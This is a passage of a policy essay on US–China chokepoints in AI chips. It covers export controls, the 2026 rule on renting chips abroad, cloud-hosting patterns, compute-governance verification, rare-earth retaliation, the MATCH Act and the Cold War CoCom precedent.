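Nvidia is the hub here. It would have to build most of the technical options into its products, and the Commerce Department would enforce the requirement. Location checks would not exclude any buyer directly, but the department could use the results to decide which buyers to refuse next time. China is already suspicious. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A year later Beijing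 denounced the plan to add the bills to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

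The rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s, compared with the thousands of chips often used to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a cloud company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among its sites. The customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies, though training one model across them would be harder.

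Private companies have to do much of the monitoring. Data centres, foundries and exporters must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The government also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. The bureau enforces the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury had also run the surveillance of SWIFT.

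Many of the affected data centres are foreign-owned and outside the United States, and Washington's authority over them comes from the chips inside. This looks like another case of cross-network weaponization, since control of chips gives the United States power over cloud computing. However, Beaumier and Cartwright developed the idea only for the semiconductor industry.

The rule could slow model development at Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported that the US government accused Moonshot of buying systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and renting time on foreign clouds. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times'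 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may not cut off that power completely, because Washington will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

### Why countries host American or Chinese clouds

Farrell and Newman's original theory mostly explained how a network comes to depend on one side's hubs. In cloud computing, two sides have hubs, and other countries may be able to choose between them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues compare three explanations for which side's cloud a country ends up using. Cloud companies may follow trade, the great powers may push countries towards their own clouds, or countries may choose according to their security interests.

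To test these explanations, they counted the "availability zones" of the three largest American and three largest Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. A zone is roughly one to three large, connected data centres. They found 526, of which 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries and territories. American companies owned 219 of those 316, and Chinese companies owned 97. They then estimated a logistic regression:

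$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{imports}_j + \beta_2\,\text{exports}_j + \beta_3\,\text{cooperation}_j + \beta_4\,\text{conflict}_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the American share of the zones in country *j*. The trade variables compare the country's trade with the United States to its trade with China. Cooperation is 1 for formal American allies, −1 for Hong Kong and for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and 0 for the rest. Conflict is 1 for countries that have been on the opposite side of a militarised dispute from the United States since 1990, −1 if the dispute was with China, and 0 otherwise.

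A one-standard-deviation shift in imports towards the United States multiplies the odds that a given zone is American by 1.46. The same shift in cooperation multiplies them by 1.35, while a shift towards conflict with the United States multiplies them by 0.67, which would reduce a 50 percent chance to about 40 percent. Exports made no clear difference. Trade and security together explained more than either did alone, so security seems to matter beyond its effect on trade. Taiwan, for example, imports much more from China than from the United States but hosts only American clouds.

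Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and the host countries' own choices explain the pattern better than great-power rivalry does. If the great powers used clouds to gain influence over countries they were also threatening, countries in conflict with a great power should have had more of its data centres, but they had fewer. This finding counts against only one kind of great-power pressure. American companies might also avoid a hostile country because of sanctions or political risk, which would produce the same result without any choice by the host. The sample is also small, and the effects lose statistical significance once the model controls for other differences between countries. The data are fairly good evidence that security and cloud ownership are related, but they don't show who makes the decision.

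Choosing a Chinese cloud may also do less to escape American power than it seems. All the large cloud data centres that the study found in Malaysia and Thailand were Chinese. But *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by the same three researchers, found Nvidia chips in both countries' clouds. Both countries are now among the five that need American licences for advanced chips. The cloud market had two sides, but both still relied heavily on American-designed chips.

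### Countries with little compute

*Compute North vs. Compute South* used a census from the same month to map where customers could rent AI chips. The six companies' public clouds offered them in only 30 countries and territories. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) that offered them. Outside the United States, only one region, in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training.

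Lehdonvirta and colleagues group countries by what the AI chips on their territory let their governments regulate. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries hosted chips suited to training, so they could require checks before a developer trains a model there. Another 13 had only older chips, which are more useful for running finished models. They could control which systems run locally but would have less influence over how developers build them. All other countries hosted no public AI compute, so their users had to rely on services that run under other countries' laws. Rich countries in this group can build data centres or press their allies for influence, but poor ones have few such options.

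The map counts regions rather than chips. It leaves out private data centres and Google's own AI chips, and it predates much of the recent construction, but its main implication for the theory doesn't depend on exact numbers. Hosting data centres gives a state authority over what happens inside them, but the United States can still decide whether they get new chips, as the November rule shows. A state that hosts little compute doesn't have that local authority either.

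### National advantage or common rules

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. Its eleven mechanisms include limits built into chips, a global register of chips, export controls and production quotas, and each was chosen to target a chokepoint in the supply chain. The proposal is based partly on nuclear non-proliferation.

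Some proposals combine national and shared aims. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that all the major powers share an interest in keeping chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and they want governments to track chips for this purpose. They also want countries to make their own advanced chips, partly to become more competitive.

These aims can conflict. Suppose Washington puts trackers in chips to keep them out of China, then offers the same trackers to verify a treaty with China. Beijing would have good reason to suspect that the data would also help enforce export controls, or that a switch meant to stop a dangerous training run would be used in a trade dispute. It would prefer Chinese chips without such features, and once it had enough of them, controls on the American-led supply chain would no longer cover everyone. Sastry and colleagues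 list such decoupling as a risk of compute governance.

The reply is that a treaty would be very hard to verify without a concentrated supply chain. If a few known factories make all advanced chips, inspectors can compare their output with the chips that countries declare. For example, if the factories have made 10 million chips and inspectors can account for 9.8 million, at most 200,000 are hidden. A single secret factory would invalidate that limit. On this view, restrictions that keep China from building a separate supply chain also make a future agreement more practical.

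The reply is right about counting, but a treaty also needs China's consent, and if the first argument is right, coercion will lose that consent. The first argument is weaker, though, if Beijing would have left the common supply chain anyway, which is possible because it was trying to replace foreign chips before 2019. SWIFT is a partial precedent, since Washington negotiated with the EU only once subpoenas were no longer enough. It is doubtful that this carries over to a rivalry, but if it does, China would probably want a share of control over the inspections, which American export law doesn't provide.

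### What inspectors could verify today

Al Ramiah and colleagues say that credible mechanisms already exist, but that not all are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed.

The methods that work now depend mostly on cooperation. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but they don't cover private data centres. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but doesn't by itself show whether the centre is training AI or running a climate simulation.

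A treaty between rivals would need something harder to fool, such as a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100, so the chip has room for them. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari thinks a realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can resist a determined state forever.

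Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if work began now, they would not be in general use until about 2032 to 2034, and by then China may have its own supply chain.

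## Does using a chokepoint weaken it?

Farrell and Newman expected that a state harmed by weaponized interdependence, or afraid of being harmed, might isolate itself from the network, turn the network against the stronger state, or rebuild it to reduce its own exposure. Their early example was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. In 2018 the United States barred ZTE from buying American products because it had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to halt most of its business within weeks, and Beijing responded by pushing for domestic chips.

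If the prediction is right, a state loses some of its power by using a chokepoint. The target might find other suppliers or make another cut-off too damaging for the state to impose, or the allies who help control the chokepoint might stop cooperating.

### How substitution reduces leverage

A buyer does not have to become self-sufficient to escape most of the pressure. Economists often model this with a constant elasticity of substitution. Suppose a foreign government controls suppliers that account for a share $s$ of a buyer's spending on some input. If that government cuts the buyer off, the buyer's cost of getting the same useful amount of the input rises by the factor

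$$(1-s)^{-1/(e-1)}$$

where $e > 1$ measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's goods with another's. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for chips.

| Share of spending cut off | Cost factor if $e = 3$ | Cost factor if $e = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.16 | 1.78 |
| 80% | 2.24 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.19 |

With $e = 3$, losing a supplier that accounts for 90 percent of its spending raises a buyer's costs by 216 percent, compared with 124 percent at an 80 percent share. A buyer that shifts that tenth of its spending to an independent supplier before the cut-off therefore avoids more than 40 percent of the added cost. Going from a 50 to a 40 percent share would only lower the added cost from 41 to 29 percent. Leverage can fall quickly because the first alternative supplier reduces the added cost the most.

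Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant power threatens to suspend trade or finance, and other countries can become less dependent on it, but they give up some of the gains from trade. Each country may benefit from protecting itself, but every country that leaves a shared system makes it less valuable to the rest, so uncoordinated efforts fragment the world economy more than is good for anyone. They also find that power rises disproportionately as a state approaches total control of an input, so countries could gain a lot of security by diversifying only a few key inputs.

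The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at their current prices, which describes advanced chipmaking poorly. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so $s$ is 1 and the cost is infinite however large $e$ is. The value of $e$ also depends on time, because a factory that can't switch to a new supplier's tools in a week might be able to in five years.

### Did the controls push China towards self-reliance?

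China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China a global centre of AI innovation by 2030. Esposito and Sergi argue that every American policy reversal makes the United States a less credible supplier and speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency. That is plausible, but they don't separate the effect of the controls from that of the earlier plans.

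Companies provide a better test, because many did not share the government's enthusiasm for domestic chips and had little reason to settle for worse ones while they could buy the best foreign chips. Huawei relied on TSMC's factories and Google's Android. After Washington cut it off, it turned to Chinese manufacturing and built its own operating system. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study that compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, attributes these changes to necessity. Xiaomi, a rival phone maker that Washington did not cut off, was subject to the same Chinese industrial policy but kept using Android and mostly foreign-designed processors. This suggests that the controls, and not only national policy, changed Huawei's behaviour. But this compares only two companies, and Huawei already designed many of its own chips and had begun work on an operating system as a precaution.

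When Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Chinese companies placed large orders, but Beijing held them back. This suggests that shortage alone did not drive the search for substitutes. There are two explanations, and both are probably partly true. One is that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American chips even when they are for sale. The other is that Beijing would have protected Huawei from Nvidia anyway once Huawei's chips were good enough.

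Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools have very likely increased China's efforts to replace foreign chips, but it is much less clear whether they have brought self-sufficiency closer. They give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but also deny those chipmakers the best tools. China is still short of AI chips, so for now the lack of tools seems to outweigh the extra customers for the most advanced chips.

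### Retaliation with rare earths

China had its own hub in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars, weapons and many other products. Most of the world's refining takes place in China. But it lacked the institution that the theory also requires, a legal system for restricting exports as precisely as the United States does. Its Export Control Law of 2020 supplied one, giving the government a broad licensing power and allowing it to retaliate against countries that abuse their own controls.

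In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers had to pause production. In late May, Washington stopped sales of chip design software to China. In a June deal, China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences and the United States agreed to ease its countermeasures. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July.

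The same thing happened in the autumn. On 29 September, Washington extended its export restrictions to foreign affiliates of listed companies. Ten days later, Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls. These covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much like the American foreign direct product rule. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) recounts how both sides suspended their measures for a year after talks in Busan, South Korea.

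That truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended its part until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Washington also formalised the extension. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same day, so the truce has not stopped Washington from adding controls.

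Retaliation weakened the American position in a different way from substitution. China was just as dependent on American design software in July 2025 as it had been in May, but Washington was no longer willing to exploit this. The timing is fairly strong evidence for this, because neither supply network could have changed much in six weeks. The two governments were bargaining over tariffs as well as rare earths. Still, Washington had given up, at least temporarily, using the link in the chip supply chain it controls most directly.

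### Which kind of leverage lasts longer?

Camba argues that American chip controls will outlast China's rare-earth leverage. A rare-earth ban raises prices, which makes new mines and refineries profitable. After a 2010 dispute between China and Japan, prices rose about tenfold by some estimates, and Japan invested in other suppliers. The refining methods are decades old and available outside China. A ban also hurts Chinese manufacturers, who need the same materials. During a disruption to shipments in August 2025, the Chinese benchmark price of one important oxide rose by about 40 percent.

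Camba thinks chips are different because the technology keeps advancing. By the time China can copy one generation, American companies have designed the next. Washington can also set precise performance limits and let companies sell older chips to China, which keeps Chinese buyers dependent and helps pay for American research.

The strongest part of this argument is that building a refinery with known chemistry is much easier than reproducing an EUV machine. The point about sales is weaker because it holds only if China keeps buying. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there and has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, so the money and dependence those sales created may be disappearing.

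Higher prices encourage Chinese chipmakers as well as Australian miners. But China could preserve much of its leverage by making its rare-earth exports cheap and reliable again, because the alternatives might then disappear again. The company that owned Mountain Pass, the main American rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell.

Many of the new projects Camba lists would reach their planned capacity only in the early 2030s, and he expects heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium to take longer than light ones. He is probably right about the long run, but the 2025 bargains depended on how much damage each side could do within months. China did well by that measure, and Camba acknowledges that China's threats secured the pause in the American affiliates rule.

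### The MATCH Act and allied resistance

The United States also needs cooperation from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, where Tokyo Electron is based. The MATCH Act would replace restrictions on particular Chinese companies with a countrywide ban on advanced chipmaking equipment, including ASML's DUV machines and Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition tools. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to impose its own.

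Servicing matters almost as much as sales, since ASML and Tokyo Electron still repair and upgrade machines in Chinese factories. Negotiators softened the bill's outright ban on servicing restricted tools to a requirement that companies get American permission. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill. Another measure in the package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither measure is law yet.

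ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, and the proposed US MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls should be "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026). Beijing has publicised the dispute through People's Daily Online, whose *U.S.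 push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) collects these objections for foreign readers.

It is much easier to object to a chokepoint than to escape it. In 2018, the EU's blocking statute failed to stop SWIFT from suspending Iranian banks. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) thinks the EU struggles to build up chokepoint power of its own because its powers are divided between national and European authorities. For example, the European Commission handles trade relations with Washington, but the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences. Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's machines from American chipmakers, but ASML would then risk losing some of its most important customers.

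ASML could also try to remove American technology from its products, but this would probably take years because it makes its EUV light source in San Diego. For now, allied behaviour supports the prediction that states will resist politically better than the prediction that they will rebuild the network.

### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds three problems in CoCom's history that could recur.

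CoCom's controls began with products of military value, but expanded as American officials came to think that the know-how behind those products mattered more. A 1976 report argued for controlling even ordinary commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to develop advanced technology. By the late 1970s the Pentagon had a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. The chip controls have expanded similarly, from Huawei in 2019 to all of China in 2022 and foreign data centres in 2026.

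Companies in member countries also broke CoCom's rules. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery. Such violations frustrated the United States and led to controls on its allies, which caused serious political disputes.

CoCom may still have slowed the Soviets down. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He had an obvious interest in finding that the controls worked, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mostly to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can make good use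 of such technology, so the paper predicts that leakage will matter more this time.

The comparison is less discouraging than the study's title suggests. CoCom lasted more than four decades despite the quarrels, so resentful allies don't necessarily leave. The Soviets could look for machine tools in several countries, whereas EUV machines come from one company that can't easily sell one in secret. DUV machines and finished chips are closer to the Cold War case because they have more suppliers or are easier to divert.

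### The economic security dilemma

Abraham Newman, Yeling Tan and Henry Farrell argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that governments now see the world economy as a contest for chokepoints, in which each tries to control as many as possible and deny them to its rivals. Governments focus on the leverage they have or lack, but not on what happens when many countries build leverage at once. The result is an economic security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to secure itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. Farrell credits the term to David Bulman and Matt Ferchen, who came up with it independently.

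The underlying idea comes from the international relations scholar Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Chokepoints seem to meet the second condition. A rare-earth refinery in Texas looks defensive because it protects American factories from a Chinese export ban, but it also takes away one of Beijing's means of deterring new American chip controls. Beijing might even use that leverage before it disappears.

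The security dilemma only partly fits the events of 2025. A pure security dilemma involves states that would leave each other alone if they were sure of each other's intentions. The chip controls are meant to keep China behind in AI, so Beijing is not misreading them, and reassurance alone would not resolve the conflict. Both rounds of escalation also ended quickly because each side could hurt the other badly, which is closer to the mutual vulnerability that Keohane and Nye described than to an endless spiral. But both sides are trying to use the truces to become less vulnerable, and if they succeed, the truces may not last.

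### Could chokepoints prevent a war?

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that chokepoints can make war less likely. They think trade's effect on war depends on what countries trade, not how much. An invader can seize an oil field and keep pumping, so trade in oil does little to discourage conquest. But if China seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan, they would soon be of little use without ASML's machines and servicing, Japanese chemicals and American software. If TSMC could make advanced chips with only Taiwanese inputs, invasion would be more tempting.

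This is a good argument that China could not gain TSMC's abilities by force, but a less convincing one that China would lose much by destroying them. Pham and Scholten discuss Dale Copeland's view that interdependence keeps the peace only when leaders expect their access to trade to continue. Export controls weaken that expectation. China would have a great deal to lose from a war over Taiwan if it could buy freely from TSMC, but it has less to lose when it is already barred from the best chips.

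China still imports large numbers of ordinary chips, so a war would still do it great harm. But each new restriction reduces that harm a little, as does each Chinese success in replacing foreign suppliers.
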